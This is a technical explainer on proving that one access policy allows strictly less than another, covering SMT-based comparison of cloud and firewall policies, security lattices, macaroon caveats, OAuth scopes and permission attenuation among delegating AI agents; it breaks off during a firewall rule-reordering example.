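# Checking that one access policy allows strictly less than another

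## When one policy allows less than another

An access policy is a set of rules that determines which requests a person, a program or an AI agent may make. For instance, a firewall policy determines which network connections go through, and a cloud storage policy determines who may read or delete which files. People who manage these rules often have to compare two policies. An administrator who simplifies a long rule list wants to know that the new list allows nothing the old one denied. A developer who gives a program some permissions wants to be certain that they are only part of the developer's own. Errors can expose private data. *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies* (Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues, 2022) describes a misconfigured cloud storage bucket on Amazon Web Services (AWS) that exposed the records of more than two million Dow Jones customers.

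Testing sample requests cannot settle whether one policy allows less than another. There are about 280 trillion possible combinations of IPv4 destination address and port alone, and most policies check more than those two fields. The alternative is to treat each policy as a mathematical object and prove statements about all requests at once.

### Policies as sets of requests

A request is one attempted action with all the details a policy may depend on, such as who acts, on what, through which port, for what amount and for how long. Each detail is a dimension. Eiers and colleagues write a request to a cloud service as a tuple of principal (the user or program that acts), action, resource and environment (circumstances such as the source address). Each rule in their model either allows or denies requests, and a request goes through if at least one rule allows it and no rule denies it.

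However its rules are arranged, an access policy divides all possible requests into those it allows and those it denies. To compare policies, we can therefore treat each one as the set of requests it allows. Two rule lists that look nothing alike may be the same policy, and changing one word in a list may greatly change which requests it allows.

Policy A is contained in policy B when B allows every request that A allows. A is strictly weaker than B when B contains A and allows at least one request that A denies. The two are equivalent when they allow exactly the same requests, and incomparable when each allows some request that the other denies. In most practical comparisons, B is a reference policy that limits what A may allow, and a request that A allows and B denies is a counterexample.

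"Weaker" here always means granting less access, which most papers on access policies call "less permissive". Elsewhere, "weaker" often means the opposite. People call a lax password rule weak, and logicians call a condition weaker when more things satisfy it. *LLM2Cert* (2026), which uses solvers to verify stability and safety certificates, calls a problem "weakened" when a small tolerance has loosened its conditions.

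All of this concerns individual requests. *Trident* (2026) points out that payments that each stay within a cap can together exceed it. Checking a limit on a total therefore requires comparing traces, which are whole sequences of requests.

### Two questions and four outcomes

Two checks are enough to compare policy A with policy B. The first is whether any request satisfies "A and not B", meaning that A allows it and B denies it. The second is whether any request satisfies "B and not A". Each check has a yes or no answer, so there are four cases.

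| Can a request satisfy "A and not B"? | Can a request satisfy "B and not A"? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | A is strictly weaker than B |
| No | No | A and B are equivalent |
| Yes | No | B is strictly weaker than A |
| Yes | Yes | A and B are incomparable |

The left-hand question is enough to check containment, which means that a change allows nothing new. Someone who meant to remove access also needs the right-hand question, because a "no" to both means that the edit did not change what the policy allows.

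Incomparable pairs are common in practice and easy to misread. Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025), in *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 write AWS policies from 47 loose descriptions, each written by a software engineer from an existing policy. They then asked the two questions of each pair of original and copy, and most pairs were incomparable. On inspection the copies were too broad, which the paper attributes to the imprecise descriptions. But excess access alone doesn't make a copy incomparable. An incomparable copy also denies something the original allowed, and a reviewer who looks only for excess access will miss this.

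### What an SMT solver does with the question

Both questions are about whether there is a request that makes a certain formula true. Programs called SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers decide questions of this form. The "theories" are the rules for particular kinds of value, such as whole numbers, strings or fixed-length patterns of bits. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues, 2025) begins with a school puzzle. In ten years Alice will be twice as old as Bob is now, and in 22 years Bob will be twice as old as Alice is now. Given the puzzle as two equations, a solver returns "sat", for satisfiable, and values that fit, which are 18 for Alice and 14 for Bob. If no values fit, it returns "unsat".

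Roughly, the solver chooses which parts of the formula are true and which are false, then passes that combination to a specialised procedure for the kind of value involved. The procedure either finds values that fit the combination or reports a conflict. The solver then rules out every other combination containing the same conflict, so it can eliminate trillions of requests without checking each one.

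A solver can also prove general statements. Barrett and colleagues explain that to show that Y follows from X, one gives the solver X together with the negation of Y. If the result is "unsat", there is no case in which X holds and Y fails. *How AWS uses automated reasoning to help you achieve security at scale* illustrates this with the statement x + y > x − y. A solver refutes it with the values x = 5 and y = −1, but proves it once the user adds the assumption that y is positive.

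To compare policies A and B, a solver checks the formula "A and not B", which is true for any request that A allows and B does not. Each dimension of a request, such as the user, file or port, becomes a variable in the formula. In *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, Backes, Bolignano and colleagues join all of a policy's allow rules with "or", do the same for its deny rules, and represent the policy as "some allow rule matches and no deny rule matches". An "unsat" result proves that B allows every request that A allows. A "sat" result includes values for the variables, which give an administrator a readable counterexample.

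The solver can also return a third result, "unknown". *SMT Solver Outputs*, in the manual for the widely used solver cvc5, explains that this can happen because the solver's method may not cover every formula of the kind in question, or because the solver may run out of time or another resource. An "unknown" is not evidence of containment, so a careful checker treats it as a failure to prove anything.

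A check is sound if it never reports containment where containment fails, and complete if it never reports a violation where containment holds. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) calls these properties no false negatives and no false positives, where a "positive" is an alarm. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a program can be sound by raising an alarm for every pair of policies, or complete by approving every pair. Security depends on soundness, but completeness also matters because people stop reading alarms that are too often false.

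Both properties depend on the formula as well as the solver. The formula must match the policy it stands for and describe only requests that can occur. Suppose B lists every action of Amazon's storage service S3 by name, while A allows anything that begins with "s3:". If any string can be an action, A allows more than B, because it also allows invented actions such as s3:FooBar. No such action exists, so reporting that A allows more would be a false alarm. Eiers and colleagues avoid such false alarms by adding constraints that admit only the service's real actions, each paired with the kinds of resource it can act on.

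AWS has proved the translation correct for Cedar, its open-source policy language. Cedar's documentation gives two theorems, soundness and completeness, for the check that two policy sets are equivalent. If the formula is unsatisfiable, both sets give the same decision on every well-formed input, and if it is satisfiable, their decisions differ on at least one well-formed input. Torlak's proofs for Cedar assume that the solver gives correct results. The solver cvc5 can reduce reliance on this assumption by producing a proof of an "unsat" result for a separate program to check.

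### Why dimensions cannot be checked one at a time

Comparing two policies field by field is simpler than using a solver, but it is unsound. Policy A can allow something that policy B does not, even if A's hosts, ports, users and other fields each stay within B's.

Suppose B allows connections to a web server on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, and to a mail server on port 25, the usual port for mail delivery. Suppose A allows only connections to the web server on port 25. A passes the one-at-a-time test because its only host and its only port both occur in B, even though B denies the only request that A allows.

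| | Port 25 | Port 443 |
|---|---|---|
| Web server | A only | B only |
| Mail server | B only | Neither |

The error arose because B restricts which hosts can be paired with which ports, and separate lists of its hosts and ports lose that pairing. The same lists would fit a policy that allows all four cells of the table, but B allows only two. The solver avoids this error because its formula keeps each pair together: the host is the web server and the port is 25, and it is not the case that (the host is the web server and the port is 443) or (the host is the mail server and the port is 25). The first alternative inside the negation fails on the port and the second on the host. The web server and port 25 therefore satisfy the formula, which means A allows a request that B denies. B also allows requests that A denies, so the two policies are incomparable.

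Checking each dimension separately gives exactly the right result when both policies are non-empty blocks. A block has one set of permitted values per dimension and allows every combination of them, so A = A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ and B = B₁ × B₂ × … × Bₙ. B then contains A exactly when each Aᵢ is a subset of Bᵢ.

If every Aᵢ lies within Bᵢ, then any request that A allows has each of its values in the corresponding Bᵢ, so B allows it too. Conversely, suppose that B contains A, and take any value from A₁, such as a host. Because A is not empty, there are values from A₂ to Aₙ to complete the request. A allows that request, so B does too, which means the host belongs to B₁. The same argument works for every other dimension. A allows strictly less than B if every Aᵢ lies within its Bᵢ and at least one Aᵢ is smaller than its Bᵢ.

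The condition that A be non-empty matters. A policy that names ten hosts and an empty list of ports allows nothing, so every policy contains it, even one that names none of those hosts. Comparing the host lists would wrongly indicate that it isn't contained.

The block requirement applies mostly to B. If A consists of several non-empty blocks, one can test each of them against B separately and still get an exact result. The problem arises when B consists of more than one block, as many real policies do. In the AWS language, as Backes and colleagues describe it, a policy is a list of statements, each of which combines a list of principals, a list of actions and a list of resources, optionally under further conditions. An allow statement without conditions is a block, but the union of several such statements usually is not.

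The obvious fix is to keep the rules whole and, for each rule of A, look for a single rule of B that covers it. If neither policy has deny rules, this test is sound, because any request that a rule of A allows is also allowed by the rule of B that covers it. But the test is not complete. Suppose A allows ports 1–100 with one rule, and B allows the same ports with two rules, one for 1–50 and one for 51–100. The policies are equivalent, but neither rule of B covers A's rule on its own, so the test wrongly reports a violation.

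A solver checks whether some port lies between 1 and 100 but neither between 1 and 50 nor between 51 and 100. Such a port would have to be greater than 50 and less than 51. No whole number is, so the solver returns "unsat". If the formula declared ports to be real numbers, 50.5 would satisfy it and the false alarm would return.

Merging neighbouring ranges before the comparison would also fix this example, but not the general case. With two dimensions, five rules can cover a grid of three hosts and three ports in a pinwheel, with four two-cell rules arranged around a one-cell rule in the middle. Together they form one block, but no two of them combine into a block, so a program that merges rules in pairs cannot merge any of them.

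### Deny lists and missing fields

A longer deny list means less access, unlike the lists discussed so far, where a longer list means more. Suppose B allows connections to every host except the payroll server, and A allows connections to every host except the payroll server and the personnel database. A has the longer list and allows strictly less. A checker that treats all lists alike, and requires every entry in A's list to appear in B's, wrongly rejects A. The same checker makes a much worse mistake if someone deletes the payroll server from the deny list, because it accepts the shorter list even though the new policy allows connections to that server. Some other dimensions are also reversed, such as the minimum length for encryption keys, where a larger number allows less.

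Reversing the comparison for deny lists doesn't fully solve the problem, because a deny rule removes only requests that the allow rules granted. If A allows port 443 and has no deny list, while B allows every port except 22, A has the shorter deny list but still allows strictly less, because it never allowed port 22 in the first place. Here too, the comparison has to be between the sets of requests that remain after both kinds of rules are applied.

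People get exclusions wrong as easily as programs do. AWS describes a storage policy meant to keep one particular account out of a bucket. Its rule allowed access whenever the account was not that one, which let in everyone else, including anonymous visitors. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes the opposite mistake, allowing too little, in a photo-sharing application. A developer splits one policy into several for readability and moves the protection of private photos into a separate rule that forbids access to them. Deny rules override allow rules in Cedar, so owners can no longer see their own private photos. The comparison tool reports that the new version is less permissive than the old one. This satisfies containment, but the developer wanted an equivalent policy.

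A missing field causes a different problem. Suppose B allows connections to two hosts, web-1 and web-2, for at most 60 seconds each, while A names only web-1 and has no timeout field. A checker that compares only the fields the two policies share approves A as the weaker policy because it names just one of B's two hosts. The correct result depends on how the system treats a missing timeout. If it means no limit, A allows a ten-minute connection to web-1, which B denies, and the policies are incomparable. If the system applies a default of 30 seconds, A is strictly weaker.

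Before comparing the policies, the checker must therefore fill in every missing field with the value that the enforcing system would use. Ignoring a missing field is unsound, as the example shows. Treating it as "no limit" is safe in A, but raises a false alarm whenever the real default is strict. In B, it can hide a violation, because it makes the reference policy look more permissive than it is.

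Fields can also be missing from requests. Backes and colleagues give two versions of a policy for a message queue, both meant to accept messages from only one source. The first requires the source to be present and to match. The second uses a slightly different operator, which requires the source to match only if the request has one. A request without a source satisfies that condition, so anyone can post to the queue. When Backes and colleagues translate a policy into a formula, they represent a field that may be missing with two variables, one for its value and one for whether it is present. The second variable lets a solver find the request that omits the source.

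### The policy that allows nothing

A policy that denies every request allows the empty set of requests, which is a subset of every set. The policy is therefore contained in every reference policy, and it allows strictly less than any policy that allows at least one request. It passes every containment check but is useless for any task.

Eiers and colleagues found a case of this on an AWS user forum. A user wanted to give a specific group access to a bucket but could not find a way to do it without letting others in. The first policy posted in response had one rule that allowed everyone to read the files and another that denied everyone that access. Denials take precedence, so nobody could read the files. A later version denied access only to people outside the group.

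Showing that a policy is sufficient for its task requires a second comparison, against a lower limit. Let N be the set of requests that the task requires. If A contains N and B contains A, then A permits the task and allows nothing outside B. The same two-question test works for both comparisons, and Backes and colleagues use it in both directions. For example, AWS's threat-detection service GuardDuty uses it to verify that new users' policies grant the permissions the service needs. Somebody still has to write N down, and checking A against B alone doesn't help with that.

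## Security labels and restricted tokens

Some permissions have such a regular structure that comparing them needs no solver. Security labels on military documents are an early example. Denning (1976) worked out the mathematics of these labels in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. The same mathematics applies to spending limits, time limits and the tokens that one program uses to give another access.

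### The order on labels

Denning assigns every file, variable and user to a security class and specifies which classes information may flow between. When information may flow from class A to class B, we can write A ≤ B and say that B dominates A. Denning argues that a consistent flow rule has to be a partial order, which means that three conditions hold:

- A ≤ A. Copying a file onto itself moves no information anywhere new.
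- If A ≤ B and B ≤ C, then A ≤ C. Otherwise a program could copy data from A to B and then from B to C, and so achieve in two permitted steps what the rule forbids in one.
- If A ≤ B and B ≤ A, then A and B are the same class. If information may flow both ways, one of the two classes is superfluous.

The order is partial because there may be pairs of classes in which neither dominates the other. Containment between policies is also a partial order if we compare the sets of requests they allow. Antisymmetry fails if we compare policy texts, since two different rule lists can allow the same requests.

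A military label consists of a level and a set of categories. The levels, from lowest to highest, are unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret. Categories restrict access by subject, such as medical, financial and criminal records in Denning's example. One label dominates another only if its level is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's.

Suppose Ana has a top-secret clearance with the category medical, and Ben has a secret clearance with the categories medical and financial. Ana has the higher level but lacks a category that Ben has, so the clearances are incomparable. Ana can read a top-secret medical file that Ben can't, and Ben can read a secret financial file that Ana can't. Such pairs are common. With four levels and three categories, there are 32 labels, and 258 of the 496 possible pairs are incomparable.

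Denning also shows that any two classes have a join, the lowest class that dominates both. A report that combines data from two files belongs in the join of their classes. Any two classes also have a meet, the highest class that both dominate. A partial order in which every pair has a join and a meet is a lattice.

The join of two labels has the higher level and every category that occurs in either label, while the meet has the lower level and only the shared categories. The join of Ana's and Ben's clearances is top secret with medical and financial, and the meet is secret with medical. The meet describes exactly the files that both of them can read. The join covers every file that at least one of them can read, but also top-secret financial files, which neither can read.

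### Reading and writing run in opposite directions

*Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) reported the first results of their work on a mathematical model of secure computers. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) presents Denning's conditions as the theoretical foundation for this model and others like it. Denning describes the rules as they worked in a system at MITRE, which published Bell and LaPadula's report. A process with clearance P may read a file only if P dominates the file's label, and may write to a file only if the file's label dominates P. The process can therefore pass information from a file labelled A to a file labelled B only if A ≤ P ≤ B, and therefore A ≤ B. For example, even a malicious program with top-secret clearance cannot copy what it reads into an unclassified file.

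If we count only reads, we can compare policies by comparing clearances. A process with clearance Q can read every file that a process with clearance P can read exactly when P ≤ Q. For writes, the order is reversed. Raising a process from secret to top secret lets it read top-secret files but stops it from writing to secret ones, so the two policies are incomparable if we count both reads and writes. The same is true of any two different clearances, as long as files exist at every label.

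These comparisons also assume that labels stay fixed. McLean (1987) pointed out that the Bell–LaPadula model does not itself prohibit changing the level of an object in use. If someone relabels a top-secret file as unclassified, every comparison between clearances remains correct, but many more people can read the file. Denning also excludes covert channels, such as one program signaling to another by changing the system's load. No request to read or write a file carries the signal, so comparing such requests cannot reveal the channel.

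### A lattice of permissions

Limits on hosts, file paths, money and time fit the same structure. For example, a program might download paid documents from several servers. Its policy lists the permitted hosts, names one folder, and limits the cost and duration of each download. It may also require a certain number of human approvals or a waiting period before the download starts.

| Dimension | Less access means | Meet | Join | If there is no limit |
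|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts | Fewer of the same hosts | Hosts on both lists | Hosts on either list | Every host |
| Folder | A folder inside the other | The inner folder, or nothing if neither is inside the other | The smallest folder that contains both | The root folder |
| Cost | A lower limit | The lower limit | The higher limit | Any amount |
| Duration | A shorter limit | The shorter limit | The longer limit | Any duration |
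| Approvals | More approvals | The larger number | The smaller number | Zero |
| Waiting period | A longer wait | The longer wait | The shorter wait | Zero |

Unlike a higher cost limit, a higher number of required approvals or a longer waiting period means less access. Listing the requests that satisfy a limit shows which direction any dimension runs. A cost limit of €50 admits downloads that cost from €0 to €50, so raising it admits more. A requirement of two approvals admits downloads with two or more, so raising it admits fewer.

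Unless the system applies its own default, a missing limit is the top element of its dimension, so it dominates every other value. The top is infinity for cost and zero for approvals. A checker that replaces every missing number with 0 therefore handles approvals correctly but treats an unlimited budget as the strictest possible one.

A checker has to compare whole folder names to decide whether one folder lies inside another. The folder /data/reports lies inside /data, but /database does not, although its name begins with the same characters.

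Here are two policies with their meet and join:

| | Policy A | Policy B | Meet | Join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts | archive, press | archive, courts | archive | archive, press, courts |
| Folder | /data/reports | /data | /data/reports | /data |
| Cost | €50 | €200 | €50 | €200 |
| Duration | 60 seconds | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Approvals | 1 | None | 1 | None |
| Waiting period | None | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | None |

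A and B are incomparable because only A allows downloads from "press" and only B allows downloads from "courts". Each policy is a single block, so comparing them one dimension at a time gives exact results. The meet is also exact, allowing a download if and only if both A and B allow it.

The join is the smallest block that contains both policies, and it allows some requests that neither A nor B allows. For example, it allows a €200 download from "press" with no approval and no wait, which A denies because of the cost and B denies because of the host. An administrator who merges two roles by taking the more permissive value in each field can therefore grant access that neither role had. Keeping A and B as separate rules avoids this, because the result is then exactly their union.

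### Weaker by construction

Comparing two policies requires knowing what both of them mean. It is easier to make a weaker policy from an existing policy A by adding a restriction R. The new policy allows a request only if A allows it and the request satisfies R. It is the meet of A and R, so A contains it whatever R is, and nobody has to analyse or even understand R.

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) presents an access token built on this principle. A macaroon is a bearer token that a program sends to a service with each request, like the browser cookie that keeps someone logged in. It differs from a cookie in that anyone who holds it can add restrictions, called caveats, without contacting the service that issued it, and then pass it on.

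The construction relies on HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Someone without the key can't feasibly compute the code, and the code does not reveal the key. Birgisson and colleagues illustrate the steps with a service that stores numbered chunks of data:

1. The service chooses a random identifier and computes s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier), where K is a key that only the service knows. The identifier and s₀ form a macaroon that gives access to every chunk.
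2. A holder adds the caveat "chunk between 100 and 500", computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, caveat), and puts s₁ in place of s₀.
3. The next holder adds "operation is read", computes s₂ = HMAC(s₁, caveat), and puts s₂ in place of s₁.
4. When a request arrives, the service uses K to recompute the whole chain and checks that it ends in s₂. It then checks that the request satisfies every caveat.

Someone who receives only the last macaroon cannot remove the caveat "operation is read". Without that caveat, the chain would have to end in s₁, which is no longer in the token, and computing s₁ from s₂ is infeasible. Deleting or editing an earlier caveat also changes the code at the end of the chain. *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) gives formal definitions of this security, and Birgisson and colleagues report that López-Alt proved it for three versions of the construction.

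A second caveat on the same dimension doesn't replace the first, because every caveat must hold. In one of Birgisson and colleagues' examples, a forum has a macaroon for reading and writing chunks 100 to 500 until 8 May 2013. It gives a user a version with further caveats limiting it to chunk 235, until 1 May, from one network address. The user could add "chunk between 1 and 1000" but would gain nothing, since the request must still satisfy the older caveats.

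A caveat can also require proof from another service, for example that a login service has identified the user as "bob". The storage service needs no information about Bob or how the login works. A solver would need a model of the login service to compare two such tokens in advance, but adding the caveat doesn't require one. In the paper's Python prototype, adding it took about 55 microseconds for a simple token.

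The guarantee covers only people whose only credential is the narrower token. The forum still has its original macaroon, and a user who obtains a copy can ignore the added caveats. The guarantee also depends on the service enforcing every caveat. In Birgisson and colleagues' verification procedure, the service collects the caveats it has found to be true and refuses the request if any caveat in the token is missing from that collection. A caveat that the service does not understand therefore blocks the request, which is the safe outcome.

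### A restriction that changes nothing

Macaroons guarantee containment but not strictness. Suppose a token expires in an hour and someone adds a caveat that it expires in a year. The new token allows exactly what the old one did. Madden (2024), in slides on combining macaroons with the authorization standard OAuth, gives the general rule that the effective expiry is the earliest of the original and any added ones, which is the meet on the time dimension.

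Whether a restriction has any effect can also change later. Birgisson and colleagues consider a storage service that initially offers only reading. Adding "operation is read" to a token has no effect at that point. If the service later introduces a delete operation, the restricted token still allows only reading, while a token with no caveat on operations could now permit deletion. Having no caveat corresponds to the top element, the set of all operations the service offers, and that set now includes deletion. They suggest that the service deny deletion to all older tokens, or that tokens state which version of the service they cover.

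A restriction can also remove too much. Adding the caveat "chunk is 600" to a token for chunks 100 to 500 produces a token that allows nothing. Adding a caveat guarantees that the new token allows nothing the old one didn't, but it doesn't guarantee that the caveat removed some access and left some. Confirming that requires finding one request that only the old token allows and another that the new token still allows.

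### "No more than before" in OAuth

OAuth is a standard that lets people give an application limited access to their accounts without sharing a password. The user approves a scope, which is a list of strings such as "profile" or "payments:read". An authorization server then issues an access token, often with a longer-lived refresh token that the application can exchange for new access tokens.

Under *OAuth 2.0* (RFC 6749; Hardt, 2012), the application in this exchange may not request any scope that the user did not originally grant. If it names no scope, the server treats the request as one for the whole original grant. The comparison is a subset test on strings. Hardt specifies that each string adds access, so under that rule removing a string never increases access, though it may not reduce it either. For example, if "write" includes the right to read, a token for "read write" and a token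 for "write" allow the same requests.

The reference policy in this rule is the original grant, even if the application has since received a narrower token. An application with a grant for "read write" can request a token for "read" and later request one that includes "write", which confuses people. In *Evaluation of Scope Management in Refresh Token Behavior* (2024), an email discussion among OAuth specialists, one participant cited a product by the company Curity in which narrowing the scope at one refresh also limits later tokens. Another replied that if an application can increase the scope back to the original, the effective scope of its refresh token may not have shrunk. That seems right, because an application's access includes whatever it can obtain by asking.

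*OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token Scope* (Parecki, 2026) proposes that servers state the refresh token's scope openly. In its example, an application receives an access token for "profile" and a refresh token that also covers reading and making payments. Someone who inspects only the access token would greatly underestimate what the application can do. The draft also changes what happens when the application names no scope in a refresh request. The application gets the scope of its previous access token, here "profile", whereas under Hardt's rule it would get all three scopes. A checker has to know which rule the server follows before it can compare tokens.

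Plain strings cannot easily express "transfer €45 to Merchant A". *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, therefore introduced structured requests made up of objects with fields for actions, locations, types of data and other details. An object with the actions "read" and "write" and the data types "contacts" and "photos" requests all four combinations, so it is a block. An application that only needs to read contacts and write photos sends two objects, and the result is a union of blocks.

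Lodderstedt and colleagues state that there is "no standardized mechanism to compare two arbitrary authorization detail requests", because each API (the interface through which programs use a service) defines what its fields mean. They advise servers against simply comparing the objects in most cases, since combinations of fields can have side effects on the access granted. They add that the scope strings of some APIs have a similar problem, so even the subset test on strings is only as reliable as the API's design.

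They offer a set of patterns instead. In their banking example, each listed action adds a separate right. When an application asks for a token that can only list accounts, the server checks that the user approved an object of the same type, that its actions include listing accounts, and that the user approved every requested location. In another API, "write" includes "read", so the server should accept a request for "read" even if the grant lists only "write". The same API could also define an "admin" privilege that covers everything. Other APIs may define privileges that do not include one another.

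A missing field again needs interpretation. One of their examples requests a payment token and gives a location but no actions. The request covers all the actions the user approved, for use at that location. Unknown fields are less of a problem, because the server must reject any object that contains one. Hardt's specification, by contrast, requires servers to ignore request parameters they do not recognise, so an application that invented a parameter for a spending limit would receive a token without the limit.

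### Whether scopes have a general order

The lack of a standard comparison matters more now that AI agents delegate parts of a task to other agents. Each agent in the chain should receive no more authority than the one before it, a property called attenuation. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue that attenuation requires a "semantic ordering" over scopes, which differs between domains. If they are right, no general method can check for attenuation.

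The claim is correct for scope names, and the examples from RFC 9396 are enough to prove it. Suppose "write" includes reading in one API but not in another. Any general rule based only on the words must give the same answer to "is read contained in write?" for both APIs. The rule is unsound for the second API if that answer is yes, and raises a false alarm for the first if it is no.

A fixed vocabulary solves the problem within one system. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) analyses skills, which are add-ons that give an agent new abilities, using the order none, read, write, admin. This makes the comparison trivial, and Bhardwaj proves that under suitable conditions no skill can acquire more authority than its declared capabilities lead to. But this order would be wrong under the Bell–LaPadula rules, where a process with secret clearance may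 write to a top-secret file that it cannot read.

Sets of requests, however, do have a general order, which is containment. It applies to both mailboxes and bank accounts, once someone has done the domain-specific work of translating each scope into the requests it allows. Even scopes from unrelated domains have a definite relation. For example, permission to read a mailbox and permission to transfer €45 are incomparable, because each allows something that the other does not. Containment does not determine which of the two is less dangerous.

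A system can also reduce authority without a predefined ordering. Ibrahim and Li's own model computes an agent's access as an intersection. An agent may view a folder only if it has an active session in the folder's scope and a chain of delegations connects it to a user who may view the folder. For each request, the system only has to check whether these conditions hold. In their example, Bob delegates to an agent for one hour, and the agent loses access when the hour ends or when its session leaves the scope.

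However, an intersection limits access only by the sets that go into it. Suppose Bob may view engineering and sales folders, and his agent has a session only in engineering. The agent delegates to a second agent, which has a session in sales. Under Ibrahim and Li's viewing rule, the second agent can see sales folders that the first cannot. It stays within Bob's permissions but exceeds those of the agent that delegated to it.

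Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, closes this gap by intersecting the permissions of every member of the chain, so an agent's authority cannot exceed that of anyone before it. Tallam names macaroons as the closest ancestor of this design. Intersection can leave authority unchanged, although Tallam describes each step as strictly reducing it. For example, if a planning agent that may read two databases delegates to an agent that may read those two and others, the intersection is still the original two. Ensuring a strict reduction would require a separate check that each delegation removes at least one permission.

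Intersections also can't help when an agent needs more access than it has, because adding a restriction can't widen a policy. Someone then has to compare the old policy with the proposed one before approving the change. The agent security system Progent uses a solver for this comparison.

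## Firewall rule lists

Adding a caveat to a macaroon never increases access, but adding, deleting or moving a single firewall rule can let new traffic through. Anyone who edits a rule list therefore has to compare the result with the original.

### The first matching rule decides

A packet filter, the simplest kind of firewall, inspects the header of each packet and either lets the packet through or drops it. A typical filter looks at five fields: source address, destination address, source port, destination port and protocol (such as TCP or UDP). Each rule gives a set of values for every field and an action, either allow or deny. The filter reads the rules from the top and follows the first one that matches the packet in all five fields. *Automated Analysis and Debugging of Network Connectivity Policies* (Jayaraman, Bjørner et al., 2016) describes the Cisco rule language, in which the filter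 denies any packet that matches no rule.

Rules usually give addresses as ranges. The notation 10.1.0.0/16 fixes the first 16 of an address's 32 bits, so it covers every address from 10.1.0.0 to 10.1.255.255. A higher number after the slash means a smaller range.

An IPv4 address has 32 bits, a port 16 and the protocol field 8, so the five fields have 104 bits. They allow about 2 × 10³¹ different packets. A machine that tested a billion packets per second would need about 640 trillion years to test them all.

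Each rule matches a block of packets, but the packets that the whole list allows rarely form a single block, because earlier rules override later ones where they overlap.

### Anomalies within one list

A rule subsumes another if it matches every packet that the other matches. Since rules are blocks, a field-by-field check is exact here. Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues (2005), in *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies*, classify suspicious pairs of rules by relations of this kind, both within one firewall and between several. Four of their anomalies occur within a single list:

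| Anomaly | How the two rules relate | Actions | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowing | The earlier rule subsumes the later one | Different | The later rule never applies |
| Generalization | The later rule subsumes the earlier one and matches more | Different | The earlier rule is an exception to the later one |
| Correlation | Some packets match both, and each rule also matches packets that the other does not | Different | The order determines what happens to the shared packets |
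| Redundancy | One rule subsumes the other | Same | Deleting the narrower rule changes nothing, unless it comes first and a rule in between has the opposite action and overlaps it |

Shadowing can disable most of a firewall. In *Semantics-Preserving Simplification of Real-World Firewall Rule Sets*, Diekmann, Hupel and Carle (2016) analysed a script of about 50 rules found online. Its author had apparently confused the option that inserts a rule at the top of the list with the one that appends it to the end. Near the top of the list, the firewall therefore allowed nearly all packets, and later rules, including one meant to "drop reserved addresses", never applied. The researchers confirmed the fault by installing the firewall on their own machines.

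Generalization, by contrast, is often deliberate. An administrator who wants to admit a whole network except one machine puts a narrow deny rule above a broad allow rule. Jayaraman and colleagues found this pattern to be common in the firewalls of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, so most warnings about such pairs would flag intentional rules.

Comparing rules only in pairs can also miss a rule that never applies, because two earlier rules can together match everything a later rule matches, even if neither does so alone.

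Finding anomalies is a different task from comparing two lists. Anomalies depend on how the rules in one list interact, and they reveal little about how much the list allows. For example, a list whose only rule allows everything has no anomalies, while a list full of redundant rules may allow very little. A list with redundant rules may also be equivalent to a much shorter one. *Firewall Compressor*, by Liu, Torng and Meiners, presents an algorithm that minimises a list without changing its meaning.

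Checks on single rules have a similar limit. *Natural Language Interface for Firewall Configuration* (2025) presents a tool that turns plain-language requests into firewall rules. Its "Safety Gate" rejects any rule that allows traffic from any source to any destination. But two rules that each cover half of the source addresses can together allow the same traffic. The tool also simulates the finished configuration with the network analyser Batfish, but in the prototype only the Safety Gate can stop a rule.

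### From a list to a formula

To compare two lists, a solver needs each one as a formula that is true for exactly the packets the list allows. Write rᵢ for "the packet matches rule i", and Pᵢ for "the list from rule i onwards allows the packet". Jayaraman and colleagues define the formula recursively, with ∨ for "or", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not":

- If rule i is an allow rule, Pᵢ = rᵢ ∨ Pᵢ₊₁. The packet gets through if it matches this rule or if the rest of the list allows it.
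- If rule i is a deny rule, Pᵢ = ¬rᵢ ∧ Pᵢ₊₁. The packet gets through only if it does not match this rule and the rest of the list allows it.
- After the last rule, Pₙ₊₁ = false, because the filter denies whatever is left.

P₁ represents the whole list. (The paper prints the last line with Pₙ, which would ignore the final rule.) The formula has one term per rule no matter how the rules overlap, so a list of 3,000 rules gives 3,000 terms.

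In some firewalls, rule order doesn't matter. In Azure's hypervisor packet filters, which control traffic to and from virtual machines, any matching deny rule overrides all allow rules, so the formula has the same form as for AWS policies. Once ordered and unordered lists are both written as formulas, a solver can compare one with the other.

### A reordering that lets a packet through

Suppose an office has these three rules, which apply to every source port:

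| Rule | Action | Protocol | Source | Destination | Destination port |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | Deny | TCP | 10.1.7.0/24 (guest Wi-Fi) | Any | Any |
| r₂ | Allow | TCP | 10.1.0.0/16 (whole office) | 10.2.0.0/16 (servers) | 22 (remote login) |
| r₃ | Allow | TCP | Any | 10.2.0.10 (web server) | 443 |

The reference list B has the rules in the order r₁, r₂, r₃. Someone tidies it up by putting the remote-login rule first, so the new list A has the order r₂, r₁, r₃. The recursive definition gives:

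- B = ¬r₁ ∧ (r₂ ∨ r₃)
- A = r₂ ∨ (¬r₁ ∧ r₃)

If a packet does not match r₂, both formulas reduce to ¬r₁ ∧ r₃, so both lists give the same result. If it does match r₂, A allows it, but B allows it only if it does not match r₁. "A and not B" is true exactly when the packet matches both r₁ and r₂, and "B and not A" is never true. B therefore allows strictly less than A, so the reordering has added access.

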